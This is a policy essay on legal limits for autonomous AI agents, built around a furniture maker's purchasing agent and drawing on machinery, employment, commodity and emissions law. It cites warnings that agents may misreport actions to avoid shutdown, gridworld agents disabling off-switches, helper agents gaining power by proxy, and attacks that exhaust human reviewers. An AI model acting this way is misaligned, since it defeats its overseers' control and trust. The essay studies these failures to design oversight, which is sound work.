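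The progress test uses running time because an agent waiting for a sawmill to reply isn't stuck. It would have stopped Ye and Tan's two agents, which kept asking each other for clarification, after about $360 instead of $47,000. Messages between agents should not count as progress, or those two would have passed the test. An agent could still pass by requesting pointless quotes, so the cap on quotes remains useful.

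None of these checks should rely on the model. A timer on the platform still works if an agent fails to detect that it is looping or misreports its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents that repeatedly replan and pass unclear subtasks to each other until they strain the system's resources. It also warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for deception, which can include misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down.

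The checks also have to cover everything the agent can do. An agent whose payment mandate has expired may still be able to send emails that commit the company to a purchase. An inspector could test revocation by withdrawing the agent's permission and then submitting a harmless action in its name through each connected system.

### Stop buttons in law

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must supply this control, as appropriate and proportionate. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the requirement will cover agents classed as high-risk once the postponed rules apply. It won't cover the furniture maker's purchasing agent,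 which isn't high-risk.

Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time and doesn't define a safe state. Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), says every high-risk system should have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy. It adds that a continuity plan may be needed to restore the work the system supported. The guidance doesn't define a safe state either. One of its examples is a smart insulin pump, where immediate deactivation could be dangerous if a patient was waiting for a dose. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which could clarify what counts as a safe state.

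Machinery law has dealt with this problem for much longer. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. In Schneider Electric's summary, category 0 cuts the power to the machine's moving parts immediately, category 1 keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it, and category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. Cutting the power to a workshop saw lets the blade coast, while using the motor to brake the blade may stop it sooner, so the choice of category depends on a risk assessment.

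A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops, which must be category 0 or 1. Resetting the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. An agent needs the same rule, because otherwise lifting a suspension could release a queue of outdated orders. The EU's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, also treats normal, operational and emergency stops separately, which gives drafters a precedent for requiring more than one kind of stop.

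A stop button also has limited value under the machinery rules. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a backup, not a primary means of reducing risk. ISO (2015) does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. An agent can place a $50,000 order before anyone reaches a button, so deployers should not be allowed to substitute a stop button for a spending cap.

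### Halting with orders half placed

Suppose a manager stops the purchasing agent at 16:00 on a Friday. Switching off the software doesn't withdraw the offers it has already made.

| Work in progress | If everything simply stops | A safer ending |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 of oak, which the sawmill will deliver on Saturday | The truck finds the workshop locked | An employee takes over the delivery |
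| A $3,000 order for ash, which the supplier hasn't answered | The supplier accepts on Saturday and the company owes $3,000 | The system withdraws the order |
| Hinges in an unfinished order, for cabinets due next week | The cabinets have no hinges | An employee sees the order on a list and decides |
| A claim for faulty timber, due by Sunday | The company loses its refund | An employee files the claim |

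In this case a safe end state means that the agent can't act, no supplier can accept an order without someone at the company knowing, and a named person is responsible for everything left over. A clause modelled on a category 1 stop could require this:

> When a stopping condition ends the agent's permission, the ordering system shall refuse new orders immediately. Within 15 minutes, it shall ask suppliers to withdraw every order they have not accepted, give a named employee a list of accepted orders and unfinished work, and cancel the agent's credentials. If the deployer suspects that an outsider controls the agent, the system shall cancel the credentials first.

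Ordinary software should carry out these steps from the order ledger, because an agent with 15 minutes left could use that time to buy more oak. A supplier may accept an order just as the withdrawal arrives, so an order should count towards the spending cap until the supplier confirms that it is cancelled. Trading firms must have kill functions, which also cancel only unexecuted orders, but a timber order leaves more practical work for people to finish.

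The four conditions that pause or end the agent without a fault in control require a less urgent response than a hijacking. When the agent reaches its weekly cap, for example, the system could use something like a category 2 stop, which would block new orders but keep the agent's notes and credentials. An inspector could test either kind of stop on an ordinary working day and then check whether anyone at the company could account for every open order.

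### Renewing a 30-day term

If a manager can renew the agent with one click, the 30-day limit is little more than a monthly reminder, and twelve consecutive terms would keep the agent running for 360 days. Banning renewal would be too strict, though, because the workshop will still need timber next month.

European employment law faces a similar problem with workers kept on a series of short contracts. A 1999 EU directive requires member states without equivalent safeguards to do at least one of three things: require an objective reason for each renewal, cap the total duration, or cap the number of renewals. Employers could then get around the rules by leaving breaks between contracts. In *Adeneler* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Greek rule that treated contracts as successive only if they were no more than 20 working days apart.

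A maximum total duration suits a one-off job such as the hotel's chairs, where a third or fourth renewal suggests that the agent is failing or that the task has grown. For standing tasks, it makes more sense to require a reason for each renewal and a stricter review after several:

> The agent's permission ends after 30 days unless a named employee renews it. Before each renewal, that employee shall record what the agent did, why the task is still needed, and whether the agent's model or tools have changed. After three consecutive terms, renewal also requires approval from someone outside the purchasing department. Terms count as consecutive if they are less than 60 days apart and the agents do substantially the same work, even if their names or models differ.

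The default matters most because the agent stops if everyone forgets about it. The written reasons may become routine, but an inspector can compare them, and twelve identical entries would be evidence that nobody was reviewing the agent.

Asking about the model also gives the company a regular chance to reconsider its caps on running time and actions. If progress continues at its current rate, the best model available when the twelfth term starts, 330 days after the first, could have a time horizon about eight times as long as that of the best model available at the start.

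## Using autonomy levels and human approval as legal limits

At each monthly renewal, someone has to reconsider the whole deployment. Between renewals, under the furniture maker's draft, a manager approves any order above $5,000. The law could require this kind of human involvement by grading how much an agent does without people, or by listing the actions that need approval.

### One agent on three scales

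*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. It names five levels after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and at level 3 a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, who only resolves problems the agent can't and signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer with an off-switch. Developers can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any level.

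DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper by the UK regulators, names its levels after the AI's role: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The scale grades sophistication as well as autonomy, since higher levels involve more planning, memory and initiative. IMDA adapts the Knight Institute's scale into four degrees of human involvement.

| Scale | What it grades | Where the purchasing agent falls |
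|---|---|---|
| Knight Institute | The user's involvement | 4 of 5: user as approver |
| DRCF | The AI's autonomy and sophistication | 3 of 5: operator, which completes a limited workflow once authorised |
| IMDA | Human involvement | 3 of 4: agent operates, human approves |

A ban on agents "at level 4 or above" would therefore prohibit the purchasing agent under the Knight Institute's scale but allow it under the DRCF's. The scales also use the same terms differently. An "operator" is a person on one scale and software on the other, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is the AI. A law that uses these levels or terms would have to specify the scale.

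A high autonomy level also does not necessarily mean that an agent is dangerous, because autonomy is separate from the range of actions the agent can take. An agent that can only read stock levels could still be at level 5 on the Knight Institute's scale.

### Duties that depend on a level

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses the Knight Institute's autonomy levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. A law might require only a log at level 3, add hard approval thresholds and a yearly audit at level 4, and allow level 5 only in a closed environment.

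Every deployer would then have a reason to claim level 3. The furniture maker could call its manager a consultant by having the agent email the manager a plan each Monday and invite comments. The agent would carry on as before if the manager never replied.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. To check a claimed level, evaluators would first run the agent without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. The least help it needed would determine its level.

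This test could fail to separate what an agent can do from what its deployer allows. An agent whose prompt tells it to consult a manager might complete the task without doing so and score level 5. The same agent could not finish alone if the ordering system held every order until a manager approved it. The certificate would therefore be more reliable for agents whose limits are enforced by the system rather than only stated in the prompt.

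### The precedent of self-declared driving levels

Carmakers have for years graded their own systems under a driving automation standard from the engineering association SAE International (2021), which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises. A Level 3 system drives under limited conditions but may signal a person to take over. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a typical driver could.

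An SAE automation level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. SAE International explains that no complete set of tests can verify the level, and that a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Under US policy in 2016, manufacturers were to determine their systems' levels themselves. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the road-safety agency would review those levels and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed.

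The SAE standard imposes no requirements itself, but California requires a permit to test systems at Level 3 or above on public roads. A manufacturer can benefit from declaring a low level to regulators while suggesting a higher one to buyers. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman describes a strong incentive to blur Level 2 with Level 4 and warns that drivers who overestimate the automation may not pay continuous attention.

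Tesla told California that its system was Level 2, but sold it as "Full Self-Driving Capability" and advertised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a decision that this name and "autopilot" were misleading. A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing. ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports that the department dropped the suspension in February 2026, after Tesla made the changes. The advertisements dated from May 2021, so the correction took almost five years, and it changed the wording but not the system's level.

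A law on agents could hold the deployer to the highest autonomy level that its declaration, advertising or logs support. This would be easier than it is for cars, because the agent platform can log which actions went ahead without human approval. But if the platform keeps that record, the law can specify directly which actions need approval. Levels would then mainly help inspectors decide which deployers to visit first.

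### An approval clause

A clause for the furniture maker could turn IMDA's advice on approving high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and large payments into tests that the ordering system can apply:

> The deployer shall configure the ordering system to hold an order until a named person approves it if:
> (a) the order exceeds $5,000;
> (b) the order exceeds $1,000 and the company cannot cancel it free of charge for at least 24 hours; or
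> (c) a failure of the goods could injure someone.
>
> The system shall show that person the goods, price, purpose and cancellation terms in plain language. Each approval covers one order and lapses after 24 hours.

Paragraph (b) would catch the $4,900 order for oak cut to special sizes, which the draft's single threshold misses. Paragraph (c) covers cheap goods with high stakes, such as a $60 set of hinges for a fold-down bed. The system should use product codes and each supplier's cancellation terms to determine which orders are reversible or dangerous, and treat an order as irreversible if the supplier has no terms on file. The agent should not make this decision, since Feng and colleagues note that agents may struggle to tell which actions are consequential.

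Approval prompts need plain language because people often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands in ordinary words. It can also ask again when a command resembles one the user already allowed but looks riskier.

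### The cost of approving everything

A stricter law could require approval for every action. If each of the furniture maker's 40 weekly orders involves about 100 actions, such as opening a page, requesting a quote or filling in a field, the agent takes about 4,000 actions a week. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 133 hours, more than three full-time jobs. At $30 an hour, the reviews would cost $4,000 a week, over three times what the company saves by using the agent that searches hardest for low prices.

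Under the clause above, perhaps ten orders a week would need approval. Even at five minutes each, they would take 50 minutes.

In practice, reviewers would probably spend far less than two minutes on each action. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve all 18 of an agent's actions spent about 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that rate, one person could approve 4,000 actions in about nine hours. A company could therefore meet a duty to approve every action with little staff time, provided its staff hardly read the requests.

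### How well people review

In Yan's experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group reviewed only the actions that an AI model referred to them. The model referred all seven, but this group blocked 53.9%.

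A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so a deployer shouldn't rely on reviewers' opinions of their own performance.

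Reviewers did far worse when the dangerous action was rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professionals used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI-based automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

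Anthropic was defending its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers were not protecting their own work, and they might have been more careful with a real company's files. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the testers had as little at stake at the beginning as at the end. The automated check still missed 11%, so it does not qualify as a hard limit, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

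Its customers also approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The difference suggests that a manager may get more from reviewing one plan for the hotel's 200 chairs than each step of the purchase. It doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans also leave more room for disagreement.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of the coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. However, experienced users may attempt harder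 tasks, and more interruptions do not show that they caught the important mistakes.

The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, a figure the company treats as an upper bound, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions are that rare, requiring approval for them would add little burden. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval for every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but Yan's results also support its argument.

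These findings fit decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review this research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that supervising an agent gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. A buyer who only approves orders may eventually forget what good oak costs. They suggest that reviewers regularly do the task without AI. The furniture maker's buyer, for example, could place a few orders by hand each month.

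Attackers can exploit tired reviewers too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. At Citigroup, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with no attacker involved. This is another reason for the seven-day spending cap to cover orders a manager has approved.

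### Measuring whether oversight is real

An inspector can easily confirm that someone clicked "approve", but needs other evidence that the person was paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Mitchell and colleagues add several measures, and warn that all such monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law and could become workplace surveillance.

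| Measure | Warning sign | How a deployer could fake a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never reject anything | Have the agent submit absurd orders for them to reject |
| Review time | Approvals take seconds, even for complex orders | Disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds |
| Requests for information | Reviewers ask nothing about expensive orders | Make them click "more details" before approving |
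| Planted errors | Reviewers approve orders that someone has deliberately made wrong | Make the errors obvious or warn the reviewers |
| Later audits | A second reviewer disagrees with past approvals | Choose a second reviewer who rarely disagrees |

The override rate is hard to interpret even when nobody fakes it. If one order in 50 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, so Anthropic's 97% figure doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. A legal minimum override rate of 5%, for example, would force that perfect reviewer to reject good orders.

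Planted errors are better evidence because the tester knows the right answer. Airport security already uses this method, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Suppose the law requires reviewers to catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of such errors would pass about 96% of the time, while one who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. A clause could provide:

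> Each month, the agent platform shall place at least five faulty orders among those awaiting approval, using examples supplied by the regulator. It shall not identify these orders to the reviewers and shall ensure that none reaches a supplier. If the reviewers approve more than four of the latest 20 of these orders, the platform shall halve the deployer's weekly spending cap until they approve no more than four of the latest 20.

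The regulator supplies the planted errors because a platform that earns a fee on each order might choose easy ones. Failure lowers the spending cap rather than the approval threshold, since a lower threshold would send more orders to inattentive reviewers and probably make them less attentive. The score will still somewhat overstate reviewers' usual performance, because adding five planted errors to about 43 real approvals a month would make mistakes unusually common and keep reviewers more alert.

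The law should also control who reviews an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the expertise to judge the work and do not benefit from approving it. A production manager who knows timber but wants a full warehouse has a reason to approve too much of it. The furniture maker could instead have someone in accounts approve the orders and ask a carpenter about anything technical.

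### A supervised agent with an unlimited goal

Even perfect reviewers might not limit how much an agent attempts. Suppose the company tells its agent to get the lowest possible price for oak and has a manager approve every request for a quote. The agent has very little autonomy, but its goal has no stopping point. The manager might approve all 2,400 requests in a week because each one is reasonable. An agent told to buy one box of screws and stop could work alone and still attempt very little.

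Human approval limits an agent's ambition only if the reviewer considers the goal or the running total as well as the next step. A manager who sees only one $4,000 order for oak has little reason to refuse it, even if it would be the tenth that month and the warehouse is nearly full. The approval screen could show the agent's written objective, the stock on hand and the orders already placed, so that the manager can consider whether the workshop needs more oak.

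## Limiting what an agent acquires and changes

An approval screen that shows the stock on hand helps a manager notice when the warehouse is filling up, but a rule could also cap the total directly. The spending, time and approval limits mostly restrict what goes into a task, so a task within those limits can still end with large holdings. In one afternoon, at almost no cost and without approval, the furniture maker's agent could collect every approved sawmill's price list and quotes that let the company buy oak at today's price for the next three months.

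### An inventory of what an agent can gain

Since extra resources help with almost any goal, the drafter needs a list of the things an agent might gather. Part of any increase is legitimate, because the task calls for it. The rest is the agent's net acquisition:

Net acquisition = holdings at the end − holdings at the start − what the task required

The table applies this to one 30-day term of the purchasing agent, using the version that searches until its budget is gone.

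| What the agent can gain | Start | End | Task required | Net acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: store credit and refundable deposits | $2,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Stock, in the warehouse and on order | $480,000 | $550,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Credentials: passwords and digital keys | 8 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Accounts with suppliers and websites | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Compute: prepaid computing time | $0 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
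| Contracts: quotes that suppliers must hold open | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Data: price records kept | 1,000 | 11,300 | 500 | 9,800 |
| Sub-agents: helper programs still running | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

During the term the agent ordered $500,000 of materials and the workshop used $430,000, so stock rose by $70,000. Of that increase, $25,000 is oak for the hotel's 200 chairs, which the carpenters haven't started to cut. No job needs the other $45,000. The agent spent an average of about $117,000 a week, under the spending cap, and the stock never reached the draft's $600,000 limit.

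Each row needs its own limit. If the rule added money and stock together, spending $45,000 of cash on $45,000 of surplus oak would produce a net change of zero. The rule should also value stock at first-day prices at both the start and end of the term. Otherwise, a 10% rise in timber prices would add $48,000 to the value of the opening stock even if the agent bought nothing.

The $600,000 limit is still useful because it catches slow growth. An agent allowed to acquire a net $20,000 per term could add $240,000 over twelve terms, raising the stock from $480,000 to $720,000.

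What the task required is the hardest figure to establish. A deployer who filled it in afterwards could always make it equal the increase, so the deployer should record it before the term starts, with the customer orders that support it. An open-ended task such as "win as many customers as possible" would need a maximum before the formula could apply.

### How commodity regulators cap holdings

American regulators limit how many futures contracts a speculator can hold, because a trader with enough contracts can move the price of wheat or oil. Congress first authorised these limits in 1936. The current rule, the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), covers contracts on 25 commodities.

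Limits are strictest in the spot month, when a contract comes due and the seller may have to deliver the goods. The CFTC sets each spot-month limit at or below 25% of the estimated supply available for delivery. For nine farm contracts, it also limits positions in other months, generally to 10% of the first 50,000 contracts outstanding and 2.5% of the rest. If traders hold 250,000 contracts in total, one trader may hold up to 10,000.

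These limits depend on market size, whereas the furniture maker's $600,000 limit is based on its own needs and covers about six weeks of purchases. A market-based limit would suit deployers large enough to affect other buyers' supply. If a region's sawmills can deliver $2 million of oak in a month, a 25% limit would stop one company's agents from tying up more than $500,000 of it. The furniture maker would probably never come near that figure, so it needs a limit based on its own needs.

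The CFTC's crude oil limit falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 in the last days of trading. A cap on an agent's credentials could likewise shrink as the agent's term runs out. For some contracts, exchanges may use "position accountability" instead of a fixed limit. A trader who reaches a set level must explain the position to the exchange, stop adding to it or reduce it. For the furniture maker, $500,000 of stock could trigger a similar review.

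### Exempting what a business needs

A company may exceed the limits for a bona fide hedge, a position that protects a real business against price changes. The position must stand in for a purchase or sale of physical goods, be an economically appropriate way to reduce price risk, and arise from a possible change in the value of what the company owns, owes or provides. *Appendix A to Part 150*, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists a manufacturer's "unfilled anticipated requirements" among the recognised hedges. The spot-month limit for Chicago wheat is 1,200 contracts, or six million bushels, but a flour mill that still has to buy eight million bushels for its own use could hold 1,600 contracts.

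This is a close legal model for "what the task required", because the permitted amount rises with the need a company can document. In 2021 the CFTC also tightened the definition, so that a hedge must always, not just normally, be connected to producing, selling or using the physical commodity. A rule for agents should be just as strict, so oak that the agent bought because prices might rise shouldn't count as required.

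A trader with a sudden need can also exceed the limit first and apply for the exemption within five business days. If the CFTC refuses, a trader who applied in good faith and reduces the position within a reasonable time has not broken the rule. The furniture maker could use the same procedure if a second hotel placed an order in the middle of a term.

### Counting related accounts as one

A trader could get around any position limit by opening more accounts. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) therefore requires a person to add together all positions whose trading they control and all those in which they have an ownership interest of 10% or more, unless an exemption applies. According to an older CFTC explanation, someone with a 10% interest in a partnership must count the partnership's entire position, and otherwise unrelated traders count as one if they act under an express or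 implied agreement.

Suppose the furniture maker splits into a chair company and a table company, each with its own agent and $400,000 of stock. Each company would be under the limit, but an aggregation rule would count their combined $800,000.

The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* web page lists eight exceptions, including one for subsidiaries that trade independently of their owners. Independence depends partly on what the owner knows. The CFTC treats an owner as aware of a subsidiary's trading if the owner can in effect control it or routinely sees the relevant information. A deployer that receives its agents' logs would easily meet that test for awareness.

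The CFTC also aggregates some accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", but drafters should be careful about copying this rule. Thousands of unrelated companies may run the same agent from the same platform with nearly the same prompt. Treating them as one would make the limit meaningless for all of them, so identical behaviour should be a reason to combine accounts only when the deployers are connected.

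CFTC staff have waived parts of the aggregation rule since 2017, after companies complained that those parts were impractical. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) explains that the latest waiver lasts until a new rule takes effect. Companies claiming an exemption need to file a notice only if the CFTC or an exchange asks for it. Staff also won't recommend action over the identical-strategies test unless someone is wilfully evading the limits. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that traders do not submit the reports the rule describes, and calls its estimates of the paperwork "hypothetical".

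The basic duty to aggregate remains, but this history suggests that a rule for agents shouldn't depend on each company reporting its affiliates. Platforms could instead attach a verified deployer identity to every agent and add up each deployer's holdings automatically. That would work within one platform, but if a deployer used several, someone would have to combine the totals.

### Measuring effects where they leave the agent

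An agent can also change things without holding them. It may waste suppliers' time, push up the local price of oak or delete a file. Emissions law has dealt with a similar problem of tracing harm to its source. Under the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, a power plant needs one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The plants measure the gas as it leaves, usually with continuous monitors, so regulators don't have to trace a damaged lake back to one chimney. If a monitor fails, the rules replace the missing data with an estimate that is more pessimistic the less reliable the monitor has been, so an operator has little to gain from a broken monitor.

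An agent's equivalent of the chimney is the connection through which it reaches other systems. The platform can count the messages, downloads, deletions and new accounts that pass through this connection, even if nobody can work out how much the agent raised the price of oak. The treatment of missing data would also transfer, so a rule could count any hour without a log as if it had been the agent's busiest hour of the month.

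The comparison with sulphur dioxide allowances fails in two ways. A ton of sulphur dioxide from one plant is chemically the same as a ton from another, but deleting 1,000 old quotes may matter less than deleting one signed contract. Plants can also trade allowances, so a single plant can emit more while the industry's total stays capped. If deployers could trade allowances to hold credentials, one deployer could collect thousands of credentials, which the rule is meant to prevent.

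### Building the limit into the agent's goal

AI researchers have tried to use impact measures to make agents limit their own effects. The agent earns reward for doing its task and loses reward the further it moves the world from some baseline.

One early version of the penalty depended on whether the agent could still return to the baseline. It reached its maximum after any irreversible step, so breaking one vase incurred the same penalty as breaking a hundred. A legal ban on "any irreversible change" would have the same fault, because a deployer already in breach would face no further penalty for causing more irreversible changes.

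Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. It uses reachability, *R*, a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another:

Penalty = the average, over every possible state *s*, of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

If each step multiplies the score by 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. In a world with four states, making the state ten steps away unreachable would add 0.90 ÷ 4, or about 0.23, to the penalty. The "max" means that only losses count.

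Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them after acting, *Q*(act), and after doing nothing, *Q*(nothing):

Score = reward − λ × (sum of the absolute differences between *Q*(act) and *Q*(nothing)) ÷ (sum of *Q*(nothing))

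Suppose the agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three extra goals if it did nothing. Locking in next season's oak would change these scores to 16, 10 and 18. The differences add up to 8, which is 0.2 of the original total of 40. The experiments set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.67, so at that setting the agent loses about 0.13 points. It will lock in the oak only if doing so earns more than that.

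Six of those eight points come from an ability the agent gained, which relative reachability would have ignored, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) is closer to a limit on acquisition. Turner and colleagues counted gains for a different reason. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, because the agent would be keeping abilities it would otherwise have lost.

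### What the experiments found

Both teams tested their penalties in gridworlds, which are simple games where an agent moves around a small grid. Turner and colleagues used five. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, breaking a vase it had just rescued, and blocking a pallet unrelated to its task. AUP gave the best result in all five games, relative reachability in three (it failed with the off-switch and the vase), and an agent with no penalty in two.

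As few as five random extra goals were enough for the agents to avoid side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) emphasises that nobody had to specify what counted as a side effect. A legal inventory can't leave this undefined, because a deployer has to know in advance what it must not do.

A simpler version of AUP disabled the off-switch because it looked only one step ahead and the benefit of staying on came later. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, much as a workshop can't operate if its stock limit is too low.

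Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported in 2020 that AUP with a single random extra goal also avoided many side effects in larger, randomly generated game worlds. Stuart Armstrong pointed out a loophole the same year: an agent could build a helper that gains power on its behalf while keeping its own measured abilities unchanged. This is a good reason to include sub-agents in the inventory. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the estimates of *Q* with any scoring function the designer chooses and adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

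A regulator couldn't simply require one of these penalties. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form of relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states. The purchasing agent runs on a language model and doesn't calculate such values. Even if it did, an inspector would be relying on the agent's own estimates. A guaranteed rate of violations also depends on the score that defines a violation. The experiments are more useful to a drafter as tests of how a rule on net acquisition could go wrong.

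### Why lawyers would argue about the baseline

Most of the failures came from the choice of baseline, and each has a counterpart at the furniture maker.

| Baseline | What went wrong in the games | The same problem in a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it | The agent delays a manager's own order to keep total stock down |
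| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescued a vase for the reward, then put it back to break | The agent returns surplus oak on day 30 and reorders it on day 31 |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | On a winding road, a driving agent that does nothing crashes, so spilling the coffee costs nothing | Any purchase looks harmless compared with a workshop that runs out of timber |

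Krakovna and colleagues got their best results with the third baseline, adjusted to include delayed effects. They acknowledge the winding road as a weakness but did not include it in their experiments.

The choice of baseline could decide a court case. Suppose a rule limits net acquisition of stock to $30,000, and the agent orders $500,000 of materials in a month. Measured from the start of the term, net acquisition is $45,000, so the company has broken the rule. The company could reply that a human buyer would have ordered $480,000 of materials that month, so the agent added only $20,000. The regulator might compare the result with a month in which nobody bought anything. Stock would then have fallen to $50,000, and the company would have to justify all $500,000 of the agent's orders.

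Courts decide what would have happened otherwise in many negligence cases, but usually after a specific injury and with expert witnesses on both sides. That is too expensive for a limit that a regulator may want to check every month. The opening stock is a less accurate baseline for measuring what the agent caused, but it is a dated record that neither side can reconstruct to suit its case. The drafter can fix its main defects separately. Counting only what passes through the agent's credentials removes the agent's reason to obstruct the manager. Measuring throughout the term, not just on the last day, prevents the agent from meeting the limit by temporarily returning surplus oak.

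### When the gains belong to the deployer

A more basic objection is that the agent doesn't own any of this. The oak, the store credit and the price records all belong to the furniture maker, so a cap on what the agent owns would have no effect. A cap on what the deployer owns would restrict the growth of a business, and a company that doubles its sales may have good reason to double its stock. Even in competition law, the Supreme Court distinguished the wilful acquisition of monopoly power from growth due to a better product or business skill in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966).

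Commodity law suggests one reply, because the CFTC attributes positions by control as well as ownership. A manager who directs the trading in someone else's account must generally count that account, even if the manager owns none of it. A rule for agents could similarly count everything obtained through the agent's credentials, whoever owns it. The company could still hold any amount of oak, provided that people bought the excess. The rule would also have to count orders that the agent chose and an employee only submitted.

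Some items in the inventory, such as oak in a warehouse, make the company richer but add little to what the agent can do. The inventory also includes credentials, accounts, compute and sub-agents, which increase what the agent can do next. A strict limit on this second group would hardly affect the growth of the business, because a furniture maker doesn't sell more chairs when its purchasing software holds more passwords. Stock could have a looser limit that rises with documented need, as the hedging exemption does.

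> Before each term, the deployer shall record the agent's holdings in each category and the increase the task requires. Anything obtained or controlled through the agent's credentials counts as the agent's, whoever owns it. The deployer shall ensure that net acquisition of stock, averaged over any seven days, does not exceed $30,000, and that net acquisition of credentials, accounts, compute and sub-agents is zero when the term ends. Agents with the same deployer, or with deployers under common control, count as one.

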